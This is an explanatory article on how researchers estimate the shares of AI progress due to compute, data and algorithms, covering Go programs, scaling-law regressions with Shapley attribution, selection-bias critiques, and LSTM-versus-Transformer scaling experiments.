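score(c) = V(c) + 1.1 · P(c) · √N / (1 + n(c))

V(c) is the average value of the positions the search has found so far beyond the move, and P(c) is the probability the policy network gives the move. N is the number of searches from the position, and n(c) is the number that tried this move. Suppose the program has made 100 searches. Move A has a value of 0.50, a probability of 0.4 and 60 searches, so its score is 0.57. Move B has a value of 0.45, a probability of 0.3 and 20 searches, but its score is 0.61, so the program tries it next. This way, the search spends little time on moves that neither network rates highly.

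AlphaGo learned partly from human games. Its successor AlphaGo Zero (2017) started from random play and learned only from games against itself. In this training, the policy network learns to predict which moves the search ranked highest, and the value network learns to predict the winner. Better networks make the search stronger, which produces better training examples. The training data therefore comes from computation, whereas in speech and image recognition people had to collect and label it. This takes a lot of computation. Wu estimates that AlphaZero, the next version, used the equivalent of about 41 years on a single TPU, Google's chip for neural networks.

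Hernandez and Brown estimate that AlphaZero matched AlphaGo Zero with 8 times less compute about a year later. AlphaZero's full training run used 4.4 times less compute, but it matched AlphaGo Zero after 390,000 of its 700,000 steps. They also estimate that a version of OpenAI Five, a program that plays the video game Dota 2, was trained from scratch to the original's skill with 5 times less compute two months later. Part of that saving didn't come from better algorithms, because the original had trained for ten months on a game whose rules changed about every two weeks. Hernandez and Brown caution that both estimates cover single research groups over short periods, so the pace can't be compared directly with that in image recognition.

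The work on KataGo shows in more detail where such savings come from. ELF OpenGo, Facebook's replication of AlphaZero, used 2,000 graphics processors for about two weeks, or 74 processor-years. KataGo surpassed it after 19 days on at most 28 processors of the same type, or about 1.4 processor-years, a 50-fold reduction. Compared with Leela Zero, a public project that trained over several years, the reduction was about tenfold. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022) credits KataGo with an efficiency gain of "several orders of magnitude", which is more than Wu's figures support.

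Wu then removed the techniques one at a time in training runs of about two days:

| Technique removed | Increase in training time for equal strength |
|---|---|
| Full searches on only some turns, fast ones on the rest | 1.37-fold |
| Forced exploration of unlikely moves, later removed from the training targets | 1.25-fold |
| Layers that summarize the whole board | 1.60-fold |
| Predicting the opponent's reply | 1.30-fold |
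| Predicting the final score and who owns each point | 1.65-fold |
| Go-specific inputs and shortcuts | 1.55-fold |

The first technique saves compute without changing the network. KataGo searched thoroughly on a quarter of the turns and quickly on the others. The quick searches allowed it to play more games, which helped the value network because each game gives it only one result to learn from. The thorough searches provided the careful analysis that the policy network needs for training.

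The six factors multiply to 9.1, far less than 50. Wu suspects that 9.1 is too low, because several techniques had little effect early on but became more useful as training continued. A short ablation understates such gains. He attributes some of the remaining difference to infrastructure and implementation.

The last two techniques rely on knowledge of Go, and together they reduce the compute needed by a factor of 2.6. AlphaZero did without such knowledge by using more compute, as Sutton's argument would predict, but the knowledge still helped when less compute was available. It is unclear how far these savings carry over to other tasks. *Engineering Efficient Self-Play Chess* (2026) notes that a different division of compute between finishing games and searching positions may work better for chess.

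KataGo also kept improving with more compute. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022) reports that KataGo's later, stronger networks had trained for over 15,000 processor-days, about 29 times as many as the version that beat ELF.

None of these figures measures the point at which neural networks first overtook older systems. Hernandez and Brown lacked the information to compare AlphaZero with the AlphaGo that beat Lee Sedol. For an older network, they only guess that a DQN would have needed at least 1,000 times the compute. A DQN chooses moves by their estimated value without searching ahead, so the guess also includes the benefit of tree search, which Go programs already had.

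### Where researchers tried the older network

Translation comes closest to testing an older neural method on later hardware. The LSTM dates from 1997, and Bahdanau and colleagues cite a proposal from the same year to translate with neural networks alone. When researchers ran LSTMs on the hardware of 2014 and 2015, combinations of these networks beat ordinary phrase-based systems and came within 1.4 points of the best one. Filling in unknown words let them beat that one too. Neural networks therefore didn't need attention to overtake the older systems, although attention greatly reduced the compute needed for good translation. The test is imperfect because reversing sentences also helped the networks, and the single deep network that scored 36.3 without attention needed fast-forward connections.

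In speech, researchers tried something close to the older method when they dropped pre-training and trained deep networks by ordinary backpropagation from random weights. These networks worked well with enough labelled speech. But they had carefully scaled starting weights and context-dependent outputs, so they don't show what 1990 networks would have achieved on 2012 hardware. In Go, the experiments and estimates compare AlphaGo's successors with one another, and the only figure for scaling up an older network is the guess about the DQN.

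## How do statistical studies divide the credit between compute, data and methods?

Retraining old networks with later compute budgets is expensive, and nobody has done it for most of the systems that won in speech, translation and Go. Statistical studies rely on published results instead. Researchers collect many models whose performance, training compute, training data and publication date they know or can estimate, and fit one formula to all of them.

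The formula is a scaling law with the calendar year added to stand for the quality of methods. In its simplest form it is

performance = a + k·ln(compute) + g·year

Here k is the benefit of more compute at a fixed date, and g is the yearly improvement at fixed compute. Dividing g by k converts a year of better methods into compute. If k and g are both 0.5, a year of better methods has the same effect as multiplying compute by e^(0.5/0.5), or about 2.7. The compute needed for a fixed level of performance then halves about every eight months.

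Publication year is a crude measure of method, because the formula treats all models published at the same time as equally well designed. Anything else that improved steadily is also counted in g, including cleaner training data and more favourable ways of testing.

### Shapley values

Once researchers have a fitted formula, they can use it to predict how an old method would have done with new compute, or a new method with old compute. Suppose the predicted accuracies are these:

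| | Old compute | New compute |
|---|---|---|
| Old method | 60% | 70% |
| New method | 72% | 85% |

The total gain is 25 points. If compute changes first, it adds 10 points and the method then adds 15. If the method changes first, it adds 12 and compute then adds 13. The Shapley value, a rule from game theory for dividing joint gains, averages each factor's contribution over the two orders. Compute's share is (10 + 13)/2 = 11.5 points, or 46% of the gain, and the method's is (15 + 12)/2 = 13.5 points, or 54%.

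The two changes add 10 and 12 points on their own. The other 3 points appear only when both changes are present, and the Shapley value splits them equally. With compute, data and methods as three causes, the Shapley value averages over the six orders in which they could be added.

An equal split can understate the importance of a new method that makes extra compute useful. Suppose the old method had stayed at 60% with the new compute. Compute would still get (0 + 13)/2 = 6.5 points, about a quarter of the credit, although it would have added nothing without the new method. The shares also depend on predictions for combinations that nobody trained, so they are only as reliable as the fitted formula.

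### Image recognition since AlexNet

Erdil and Besiroglu applied this approach to 124 image classifiers tested on ImageNet. They took at most three models from each source paper and left out later re-implementations. They also left out networks designed by architecture search, which would exclude EfficientNet. Most papers don't report training compute, so Erdil and Besiroglu estimated it from each network's design and the number of passes through the data, or from the hardware and training time.

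Their formula multiplies two terms, one for compute and one for data:

accuracy = σ(C) × σ(D)

C = 0.889 + 0.159·(year − 2012) + 0.154·ln(compute)

D = 1.783 + 0.019·(year − 2012) + 0.063·ln(data)

Here σ is the sigmoid function, so each term lies between 0 and 1. Because the terms multiply, a shortage of either compute or data limits accuracy. Compute and data are measured relative to AlexNet's, so both logarithms are zero for AlexNet. Its predicted accuracy is σ(0.889) × σ(1.783) = 0.709 × 0.856, or about 61%.

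One year of progress adds 0.159 to C, as much as multiplying compute by e^(0.159/0.154), or about 2.8. Either change raises AlexNet's predicted accuracy to about 63%. When accuracy is high, the formula approximates an ordinary scaling law in which the coefficient A falls each year while the exponent stays fixed. It therefore counts all progress as a shift of the curve and can't show whether the exponent changed.

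The central coefficients give a halving time of about eight months. Erdil and Besiroglu also refitted the formula to many random resamples of their data and got an average of 8.95 months, with a 95% interval of 3.55 to 25.4 months. Over the seven years from AlexNet to EfficientNet, a halving time of 8.95 months would cut compute 670-fold. A halving time of 25.4 months would cut it about 10-fold, and one of 3.55 months about 13-million-fold. That range includes the measured 44-fold reduction, but also almost any other plausible figure.

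The interval is wide partly because quite different sets of coefficients fit about equally well. The coefficients for data were especially unstable, so Erdil and Besiroglu used a statistical penalty to keep them realistic. They also assumed a constant rate of progress, because they had too few early models to estimate a separate rate for each year.

They then calculated Shapley shares for pairs of well-known networks. In this selection from their results, ResNeXt-101 is a variant of the residual network, BiT-L is a very large residual network, and the two ViT models are large vision transformers:

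| From | To | Methods | Compute | Data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | ResNet-50 | 65% | 35% | – |
| AlexNet | ResNeXt-101 | 71% | 29% | – |
| AlexNet | BiT-L | 41% | 47% | 12% |
| AlexNet | ViT-e | 42% | 44% | 15% |
| ResNet-50 | BiT-L | 31% | 47% | 22% |
| ResNet-50 | ViT-H/14 | 35% | 43% | 21% |
| ResNeXt-101 | BiT-L | 25% | 50% | 25% |
| ResNeXt-101 | ViT-e | 30% | 42% | 28% |

Methods account for most of the improvement in the first years after AlexNet, but only 25% to 35% of the improvement from the two smaller residual networks to the later large models. The formula assumes a constant pace of invention, so this drop can only reflect faster growth in compute and data and isn't evidence that invention slowed down.

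The 65% for ResNet-50 describes the average progress of methods between the dates of the two networks, not the effect of residual connections. The formula includes only a network's date, compute and data, not its design, so any other network that matched ResNet-50 on those three would have received the same share.

Some of the published figures are inconsistent. Error supposedly fell by 23.7 points from AlexNet to ResNet-50 and by another 10.4 from ResNet-50 to BiT-L, but by only 24.2 from AlexNet to BiT-L, so at least one of these figures must be wrong. The shares may still be right, since they come from the formula. They also hardly changed when Erdil and Besiroglu measured progress in log-odds, a scale on which going from 98% to 99% accuracy counts for more than going from 60% to 61%.

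They also split the credit for methods, attributing 4 to 11 times as much of the improvement to better use of compute as to better use of data. The year coefficient for data, 0.019, was too small to distinguish from zero.

### Language models from 2012 to 2023

Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models*, extended the method to text. They used 231 models tested on Wikipedia articles or on the Penn Treebank, a standard collection of English text. The measure of performance is the loss on predicting the next token. Their formula is

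L = (A/N^α)·e^(−a·t) + (B/D^β)·e^(−b·t)

N is the number of parameters, D is the number of training tokens and t is the time in years. The coefficients a and b are the yearly progress in using parameters and data. Dividing each by its exponent gives the yearly growth in efficiency:

- For parameters, a/α = 0.004/0.068 = 0.06, or about 6% a year.
- For data, b/β = 0.036/0.040 = 0.9, or about 2.5-fold a year.

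Training compute is proportional to the number of parameters (N) times the amount of training data (D), so the two gains multiply to about 2.6-fold a year. At that rate, the compute needed to reach a given level of performance halves every 8.7 months. Ho and colleagues resampled the data and found a median halving time of 8.4 months, with a 95% interval of 4.5 to 14.3 months.

The total is more reliable than its two parts, a and b. Neither part differs significantly from zero by itself, and when one is higher in a resample, the other tends to be lower. The evidence that data efficiency dominates is therefore weak, and its apparent dominance could reflect cleaner text as easily as better learning methods.

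Ho and colleagues compared about 90 versions of the formula by how well each predicted results left out of the fit. The ten best versions together gave a median halving time of 7.8 months, with an interval of 1.5 to 17.6 months. Versions in which the exponents changed over time predicted the left-out results almost as well as the preferred version. The data are therefore compatible with changing exponents, although the headline figure assumes they are fixed.

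### The 22,000-fold total

Ho and colleagues extended this trend from 2014 to 2023 and estimated that better methods had improved language models as much as about 22,000 times more compute would have. Over the same years, the compute used in large training runs grew roughly a million-fold. Multiplying the two gives a 22-billion-fold increase in effective compute. On a logarithmic scale, slightly under two-thirds of that growth came from physical compute.

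A small change in the halving time greatly changes the total gain. Over nine years, a 22,000-fold gain requires a halving every 7.5 months. The preferred estimate of 8.4 months gives a gain of about 7,400-fold, and the ends of its interval give roughly 190-fold and 17-million-fold.

Ho and colleagues call the extrapolation naive. They observed no gain of even 10,000-fold between any two models in their data, though they wouldn't expect to, because early researchers didn't train models on enormous budgets. They also warn that some inventions help only at large scale and others only at small scale. Retraining older designs is a better check on the figure.

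A simpler comparison measures how much compute later models needed to match three well-known ones. The compute needed halved every 14.9 months for Megatron-LM, every 5.9 months for GPT-2 and every 6.9 months for Gopher. These results agree with the main estimate about as well as could be expected, but the choice of model changes the rate by a factor of 2.5.

Changes in testing may also have inflated the estimate. A language model predicts a word better if it can use more of the preceding text, and the amount models can use has grown over the years. Rough calculations by Ho and colleagues suggest that the drop in loss from longer inputs was 10% to 60% as large as the drop from the whole yearly trend. Whether this is measurement error or real progress is debatable, since several inventions were partly meant to handle long texts.

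The Shapley shares for language give methods much less credit than those for images. The 2012 model here is a simple recurrent network:

| From | To | Compute (parameters and data) | Methods |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recurrent network, 2012 | LSTM, 2016 | 59% | 41% |
| Recurrent network, 2012 | GPT-3, 2021 | 81% | 19% |
| LSTM, 2016 | Transformer, 2018 | 79% | 21% |
| Transformer, 2018 | GPT-2, 2019 | 95% | 5% |
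| Transformer, 2018 | GPT-3, 2021 | 93% | 7% |

The halving times for images and language are nearly the same, so the difference in shares probably comes mostly from the faster growth of language models and their training data.

The comparison between the LSTM and the Transformer shows why the year is a weak measure of method. The whole network design changed, but methods get only 21% of the credit because the two models are only two years apart. Ho and colleagues therefore fitted another version of the formula with an extra factor for Transformers. It gave the Transformer a compute-equivalent gain of 7.2, with an interval of 3.3 to 45.7. On a logarithmic scale, the 7.2-fold gain is about a fifth of the 22,000-fold total.

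The estimate was nearly the same at 10^22 FLOP (6.6) as at 10^25 (7.2). This is weak evidence about real Transformers, because the extra factor reduces the loss by the same percentage at every scale.

### Compute and time rose together

The credit in all these studies depends on separating the effect of compute from the effect of time, but both increased together. Suppose compute grows fourfold a year, which is 0.6 on a base-10 logarithmic scale, and performance rises by 1.2 points a year. If every model uses the typical compute of its time, all of these explanations fit perfectly:

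| Points per tenfold increase in compute | Points per year from methods | Implied yearly fall in compute needed |
|---|---|---|
| 2.0 | 0 | none |
| 1.0 | 0.6 | 4-fold |
| 0.5 | 0.9 | 63-fold |

In each row, 0.6 times the first number plus the second equals 1.2, so more data of the same kind would not help to choose between the rows. Only models that depart from the trend would help, such as small models published late or unusually large ones published early.

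Gundlach and colleagues raise a more basic doubt. If a few inventions steepen the curve relating performance to compute, their measured benefit grows as compute grows, even if nobody invents anything new. In a regression on the calendar year, this would appear as steady progress in methods, even though steady growth in compute caused it.

### Whitfill's selection-bias objection

Models that depart from the trend can also distort the estimated rate of algorithmic progress. In 2023, for instance, a small model may have come from a university and a large one from a leading company, and the two probably differed in method as well as size. *Note on Selection Bias in Observational Estimates of Algorithmic Progress* (Whitfill, 2025) shows how such differences bias the estimate.

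Suppose one laboratory uses ten times as much training data as another in the same year, and its methods are twice as efficient. Its advantage is equivalent to 20 times the data. The formula assumes both laboratories' methods are equally good, so it attributes the whole advantage to the tenfold difference in data and overestimates the value of data by about 30%. An improvement that would really take three times the data appears to take only 2.3 times. The study therefore underestimates how much methods have improved.

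If the laboratory with more data has methods half as efficient, its advantage equals that of only five times the data. More data then looks less useful than it is. The same improvement appears to take 4.8 times the data, so the study overestimates progress. In both cases the year coefficient also shifts, which makes the error larger.

Whitfill thinks companies with better methods could use either more data or less. The companies with the largest datasets may also have the best engineers. But a company with better methods can release the leading model with less data than its rivals, so it has less reason to pay for more.

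He simulated how large the error could be, using the actual dataset sizes and dates from the 2024 language study. He set the true improvement in data efficiency at 45% a year and varied the correlation between a laboratory's methods and the size of its dataset. With a correlation of 0.5, the standard analysis estimated 16.5% a year, and with −0.5 it estimated 93%. In *Selection Bias in Observational Estimates of Algorithmic Progress* (2025), his summary of the work, he puts the possible error at up to fourfold in either direction. The size of the error depends on how much he assumes methods vary between laboratories, so he advises against taking the exact numbers too seriously.

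Whitfill also suggests, more speculatively, that the language study may have overstated the rate of progress ninefold. Experiments that vary the amount of data but keep the method fixed have found an exponent β of about 0.37, while the language study found about 0.04. The rate of progress is b/β, so a β nine times larger makes the rate nine times smaller. With the larger β and the study's own value of b, data efficiency would improve by about 10% a year instead of 2.5-fold.

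There is good reason to doubt this correction. Ho and colleagues left out the floor E, which makes exponents look smaller. The omission reduces b by about the same factor as β, so the ratio between them changes little. If the missing E explains part of the difference between 0.37 and 0.04, replacing β without also increasing b gives a rate that is much too low. Ho and colleagues got similar exponents when they added E, although they say their data are too poor to estimate E well. They attribute the difference mainly to the limited range of model sizes in their data. Whitfill calls the ninefold figure a first pass and notes that the exponents could differ for many reasons.

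The objection to the method holds even if the ninefold correction is wrong. In a later newsletter from Epoch AI, Anson Ho, one of the study's lead authors, accepts that the assumption that all laboratories have equal methods is false and calls the criticism "potentially quite a devastating rebuttal". The newsletter also gives a much wider interval for the study's result, recalculated with updated data. Compute requirements may have fallen by between 1.5-fold and 64-fold a year.

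### Newer estimates

One way to avoid both problems is to measure the effect of compute within a family of models that share methods and data. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025) did this for recent language models in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*. They first had to put the models on a common scale, because most tests become too easy within a few years. They used the overlap among 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 tests to estimate each model's capability and each test's difficulty.

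They then used the formula

capability = k·ln(compute) + b

where b is the quality of a model's methods. To find k, they compared larger and smaller models within three generations of Meta's Llama models, which gave an average of 0.168. At the frontier, b rose by 0.297 a year. The compute needed for a given capability therefore fell by a factor of e^(0.297/0.168), or about 6, each year.

The result depends heavily on which model family k comes from. The rate is 4-fold a year with k from Llama 2 and 20-fold with k from Llama 3.1, and the intervals together run from 1-fold to 50-fold. Each family contributed only four models. Ho and colleagues were suspicious of the Llama 3.1 figure but had no strong reason to exclude it.

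They also estimated k from all the models at once, which mixes the effect of compute with that of better methods. This raised k to 0.22 and cut the estimated rate from 6-fold to 2.7-fold a year. One would expect changes in this direction if models with more compute also tended to have better methods, and the size of the changes gives some idea of how much that correlation can matter.

Another recent estimate uses a different measure of capability, the time horizon defined by the research organization METR. A system's time horizon is how long skilled people take to do tasks that the system completes half the time. In *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025), Whitfill, Snodin and Becker divided the growth rate of the time horizon by its sensitivity to compute, then subtracted the growth of physical compute. This left an improvement in methods of about 3.5-fold a year.

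Other studies measure *catch-up progress*, or how quickly developers find ways to match an existing model with less compute. Aaron Scher of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that studies risks from AI, looked for the least compute any model had used to reach each of several capability levels between 2023 and 2025. The compute needed fell by a median of 16-fold a year across these levels, and by nearly 60-fold a year in an average weighted by his judgement of which levels were most informative.

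The critics mainly object that a few models trained with unusually large amounts of compute could produce such high rates. If a company uses far more compute than a capability requires, the next model with that capability will seem to show a great advance in method. GPT-5, for example, came out about a month after Grok 4 and performed similarly with around a fifth of the compute. If that pace held for a year, the compute required would fall by a factor of 5^12, or about 244 million. When Scher removed Grok 3 and the largest Llama 3.1 model, the weighted average fell from 57-fold to 44-fold but the median stayed at 16, so the objection applies mainly to the weighted average.

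Catch-up progress should also be faster than progress at the frontier. A developer who wants to match an existing model can train a smaller one on its answers, which is called distillation. The compute spent on the larger model usually isn't counted in the smaller model's total. A developer trying to surpass the best existing model can't save compute this way.

These are the main estimates, converted to yearly rates where necessary:

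| Study | Yearly fall in compute needed | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Erdil and Besiroglu, images | 2.5-fold | 1.4 to 10 |
| Ho and colleagues, language, 2024 | 2.7-fold | 1.8 to 6.3, later 1.5 to 64 |
| *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* | 3.5-fold | 1.9 to 37 |
| Ho and colleagues, 2025, within model families | 6-fold | 1 to 50 |
| The same study, matching earlier capabilities | 10-fold | 2 to 400 |
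| Scher, catch-up progress | 16-fold to 60-fold | 2 to 200 |

The ranges are not strictly comparable. Most are 95% intervals, but Scher's is an 80% interval around his overall guess of 20-fold, and the range of 2 to 400 is the spread between capability levels. Unlike the 2024 study, the recent language estimates also include some *post-training*, the further training that turns a text predictor into an assistant or a reasoning system.

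Ho's best guess in the Epoch AI newsletter is that efficiency improves about 10-fold a year across all stages of training, with an 80% range of 2-fold to 50-fold. He finds it hard to believe that new algorithms alone could explain such fast progress. GPT-2 and DeepSeek-V3 were released almost six years apart, so at 10-fold a year their efficiency would differ about a million-fold, yet their designs are fairly similar. He suspects that better data and inventions whose benefits grow with scale explain much of the difference.

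Published results do little to show whether the benefits grow with scale. *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (2026) reports a regression that lets the effect of compute change over time and gives each developer its own level of quality. On a test of exam-style questions, the coefficient on compute was 0.642 for models from late 2022 to the third quarter of 2023, and 0.128 higher for models from the next three quarters. The estimated change was positive in every later period, as expected if the benefits grow with scale, but it was never statistically significant.

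## Did the Transformer shift the curve or tilt it?

Training an old design and a new one at several compute budgets and comparing their curves shows more directly whether a method's benefit grows with scale. The Transformer is the natural design to test because it replaced the LSTM in language models after 2017, shortly before training compute rose sharply. If it shifted the curve, it saved every developer the same proportion of compute, whereas a tilt would mean that much of its value came from the compute developers added later.

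### How the two networks read

An LSTM reads a text one token at a time and updates a memory after each one. Danieli, Rodríguez and colleagues (2025), in *ParaRNN*, give the rule for a common variant. For each number c in the memory and its output h, it is

c_t = f_t·c_(t−1) + (1 − f_t)·z_t

h_t = o_t·tanh(c_t)

z_t is the new content, and f_t and o_t are gates, numbers between 0 and 1. The network calculates all three from the current token and its previous state. If the memory holds 2, the new content is −1 and f_t is 0.9, the memory becomes 0.9 × 2 + 0.1 × (−1) = 1.7. When f_t stays close to 1, the memory keeps a value almost unchanged for many steps.

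Each step needs the previous step's result, so the program can't start on token 1,000 until it has finished the first 999. A graphics processor can process many texts at once, but it has to process the tokens within each text in order.

A Transformer has no such memory. It applies attention within a single text, comparing each token with the earlier ones and averaging their vectors, weighted by relevance, much as Bahdanau and colleagues' translation network did with source words. A small network then processes each result, and the next layer repeats the procedure. During training the whole text is already available, so each layer can process all the tokens at once. A 30-layer Transformer goes through a 1,000-token text in 30 successive steps, while a one-layer LSTM needs 1,000. But because attention compares pairs of tokens, its computation grows faster than the length of the text. A text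 of 1,000 tokens has about 500,000 pairs, and one of 10,000 tokens has about 50 million.

Reading in parallel saves time but not operations, so it doesn't show up on a curve that plots loss against FLOP. It still matters, because a training run that would take decades is impractical. Ho and colleagues note that their estimate of the Transformer's gain may be too low, since the design may also have made it easier to use large amounts of compute productively.

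### How a tilt makes the gain grow

Suppose an old method follows L − E = A·C^(−a) and a new one follows L − E = B·C^(−b), with b larger than a. To find the compute C_new at which the new method matches the old one, set the two losses equal:

A·C^(−a) = B·C_new^(−b)

Solving for C_new and dividing C by it gives the compute-equivalent gain:

f(C) = C/C_new = (A/B)^(1/b) · C^(1 − a/b)

If the exponents are equal, the power of C is zero and the gain is the same at every budget, which is a shift. With a = 0.08 and b = 0.10, the gain grows as C^0.2. A thousandfold increase in compute multiplies the gain by 1,000^0.2, or about 4, so a method that cut compute by a factor of 5 at a small budget would cut it by a factor of about 20 at a budget a thousand times larger.

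In this formula C is the old method's compute, the convention that Gundlach and colleagues use. If C is the new method's compute instead, the same pair of curves gives a power of b/a − 1, or 0.25 in the example, and a thousandfold rise in C multiplies the gain by 5.6.

### Small gains from single changes

Gundlach and colleagues published the most direct test of the Transformer in November 2025 and later revised it. Unless marked otherwise, the figures here come from the latest revision. They began with a Transformer of 3.6 million parameters and reverted one component at a time, tuning the learning rate for each version. They then compared the compute needed to reach a loss of 5.3, the lowest that every version could reach:

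| Newer component | Older component | Gain |
|---|---|---|
| SwiGLU non-linearity | GeLU non-linearity | 1.17-fold |
| Rotary encoding of word order | Sinusoidal encoding | 1.44-fold |
| Normalization before attention | Normalization after attention | 1.87-fold |
| RMSNorm, which skips subtracting the mean | Layer normalization | 1.09-fold |
| Cosine decline of the learning rate | Other common schedules | under 1.05-fold |
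| AdamW optimizer | Stochastic gradient descent with momentum | 1.67-fold |

None of these changes reaches twofold. The group relied on other studies for an estimate of at most twofold for mixture-of-experts models, in which each token passes through only part of the network. They left out tokenizers, the programs that split text into tokens, because it is hard to compare losses between models that use different ones. One study they cite found that an inefficient tokenizer raised training costs by 68%.

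The gains also overlap. Multiplying the separate improvements from the LSTM to the modern Transformer predicts a 21.7-fold gain, but the modern Transformer needed only 7.9 times less compute than the LSTM. Reverting one component at a time can exaggerate that component's value. Gundlach and colleagues compare this to putting a Ford Model T engine into a modern car, which would probably run worse than the original Model T because the rest of the car was built for a different engine.

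The size of the overlap depends on how it is measured. Curves fitted to many runs give a 7.9-fold gain for the whole path from the LSTM and a 1.33-fold gain from updating an early Transformer. Individual training runs give 5.9-fold and 2.7-fold, respectively. The separate gains of the four updates predict 3.55-fold, so the individual runs show only moderate overlap among those updates. For the whole path from the LSTM, the gap between 5.9 and 21.7 is still wide.

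### The LSTM falls behind

For the scaling runs, they trained LSTMs of 1.6 to 20.5 million parameters and Transformers of 1.6 to 29 million on C4, a collection of web text. They took the best loss at each budget from 10^16 FLOP upwards, subtracted a floor of 1.9 and fitted a power law:

| Network | Exponent | Coefficient A |
|---|---|---|
| LSTM with one layer | 0.067 | 39.7 |
| Transformer with older components | 0.089 | 74.9 |
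| Modern Transformer | 0.093 | 86.2 |

The LSTM's curve is clearly flatter. With these exponents, 1 − a/b is 0.28, so each tenfold rise in the LSTM's compute makes the modern Transformer's advantage about 1.9 times larger. The measured gap grows as the formula predicts. The Transformer needed 7.9 times less compute at a loss of 5.3 and 29 times less at 4.4. Gundlach and colleagues estimate that the Transformer's gain over the LSTM was 77-fold at the compute of leading models in 2017. This is a fairly short extrapolation, since that budget is roughly ten times larger than their biggest runs.

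The fitted curves for the LSTM and the modern Transformer have different slopes, so they must cross. They do so at about 10^13 FLOP, far below the tested range, and the LSTM would do better below that point. Ho and colleagues also mention evidence that LSTMs can be more efficient than Transformers at small scales.

The two Transformers have nearly the same exponent, which suggests that the updates since 2017 mostly shifted the curve. Replacing AdamW with stochastic gradient descent also made little difference to the slope. But if the small gap between the Transformers' exponents, 0.089 and 0.093, is real, a millionfold rise in compute would make the updates about 1.8 times more valuable.

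### Rebalancing model size and data

The second scale-dependent change is in how developers divide a compute budget between a larger model and more text. In 2020, Jared Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI recommended putting most of any increase into the model. Under their rule, ten times the compute means about 5.4 times the parameters but only 1.9 times the data. The Chinchilla study of 2022 found that both should grow by roughly 3.2 times. Later researchers traced the error in the older rule to using small models, leaving some parameters out of the count, and giving every model size the same warm-up period.

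Gundlach and colleagues calculated what the mistake cost by taking the Chinchilla study's loss formula as true:

L = 1.69 + 406.4/N^0.34 + 410.7/D^0.28

N is the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. With 10^23 FLOP, the Kaplan rule gives a model of about 220 billion parameters trained on 75 billion tokens. Its loss is 0.43 above the floor, and the shortage of data accounts for 0.37 of that. The split that minimizes the formula is about 15 billion parameters and 1.1 trillion tokens, with a loss 0.31 above the floor. A balanced model could match the unbalanced one with about a seventh of the compute. The same calculation at other budgets gives these gains:

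| Compute (FLOP) | Gain from rebalancing |
|---|---|
| 10^16 | 2.6-fold |
| 10^19 | 1.0-fold |
| 10^21 | 1.8-fold |
| 10^22 | 3.4-fold |
| 10^23 | 7.3-fold |

The two rules do equally well around 10^19 FLOP, within the range that Kaplan's group studied, which helps explain why the mistake was easy to miss. At very large budgets, the shortage of data becomes the main limit on the loss under the Kaplan rule. The loss then falls with an exponent of only 0.076, compared with 0.154 for balanced training. The tilted-curve formula gives an exponent of 1 − 0.076/0.154 ≈ 0.51 for the gain, so the gain eventually grows with about the square root of compute.

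Ho and colleagues had estimated a smaller benefit, from 1.75-fold for models the size of GPT-2 to 4-fold for PaLM, a Google model with 540 billion parameters. They calculated the older rule's loss with Kaplan's formula rather than the Chinchilla formula. Developers did make the mistake of training large models on too little data. They trained GPT-3 and PaLM on fewer than two tokens per parameter, close to what Kaplan's group recommended and far below the roughly 20 that the Chinchilla study recommended.

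### Extending the curves to 2023

Gundlach and colleagues combined all these gains, extended them to the compute of leading models in 2023, and got a total gain of 3,360-fold. The move to Transformers and the rebalancing together contribute a factor of about 1,270, or 88% of the total on a logarithmic scale, and everything else contributes a factor of about 2.6. Ho and colleagues extrapolated a gain of 22,000-fold, which is between six and seven times as large. Data, tokenizers and many small inventions could explain some of the difference.

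MIT FutureTech, which ran the study, concludes that growing compute may be driving what looks like algorithmic progress. But the extra compute would not have produced the gain without the Transformer.

The 3,360 figure is rough. The largest runs used about 2 × 10^17 FLOP, and the leading models of 2023 used tens of thousands of times more, so small errors in the slopes produce large errors in the estimate at that scale. The group tested this by raising and lowering the difference between the two exponents by a quarter. When they held the loss at 10^16 FLOP at its measured value, the total ranged from 485-fold to 35,860-fold. When they held the coefficient A fixed instead, it ranged from 17-fold to 2.16-million-fold, but this also changes the losses they had measured, so the narrower range is fairer.

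The first version of the study put the total at 6,930-fold, about twice the revised figure, even though it measured a slightly smaller gap (6.28-fold) between the LSTM and the Transformer at a loss of 5.3. Both versions attribute nearly nine-tenths of the total to the same two changes, so that share seems more reliable than the total.

The slope of the LSTM's curve is the most questionable input. The curve fits the data tightly, but that does not rule out the possibility that someone else could have trained a better LSTM. Gundlach and colleagues took most of their settings from a careful 2017 study of LSTMs and turned off dropout, which lowered the loss of a small model from 6.5 to 5.9. They tuned the learning rate at many sizes, using short trial runs, but could not repeat a full search of the other settings at every scale. They acknowledge that better settings could narrow the gap or change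 its slope, and that researchers needed years to learn how to scale Transformers.

Two choices may have held the LSTM back. It traced errors back through only 32 tokens at a time, while the Transformer could learn from connections across all 128 tokens of each training passage. It also kept a single layer as it grew, while the Transformers became deeper as well as wider. The group did try two-layer LSTMs, which did worse at every size and had a flatter curve. But without residual connections, depth often fails to help for reasons unrelated to the amount of compute.

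### The same models, different rates of progress

If gains grow with scale, the measured rate of progress depends on the older method chosen for comparison. Gundlach and colleagues illustrate this with a series of modern mixture-of-experts Transformers that differ only in compute, which grows each year with leading developers' budgets. Their efficiency gain over LSTMs grows by 63% a year, but their gain over ordinary "dense" Transformers, in which every token uses the whole network, stays at twofold, so measured annual progress is zero.

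Both figures are correct, and nobody in the example invents anything after the first year. The 63% arises because an LSTM would fall further behind with each increase in compute. A developer who already uses Transformers can't benefit from this widening gap, because they have already abandoned the LSTM.

This complicates any forecast that extends a past rate of algorithmic progress. The rate measured against a fixed old method could stay high for years while the best current methods hardly improved. Forecasting what developers will gain from new ideas requires comparing those ideas with the methods developers use now.

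### The Transformer's gain in other estimates

The first version of the study cites Ho and colleagues for a 60-fold gain from replacing the LSTM with the Transformer, but their estimate is 7.2-fold. The larger number probably comes from the 61-fold saving in translation that Hernandez and Brown measured, which Ho and colleagues quote as an example just before their own result.

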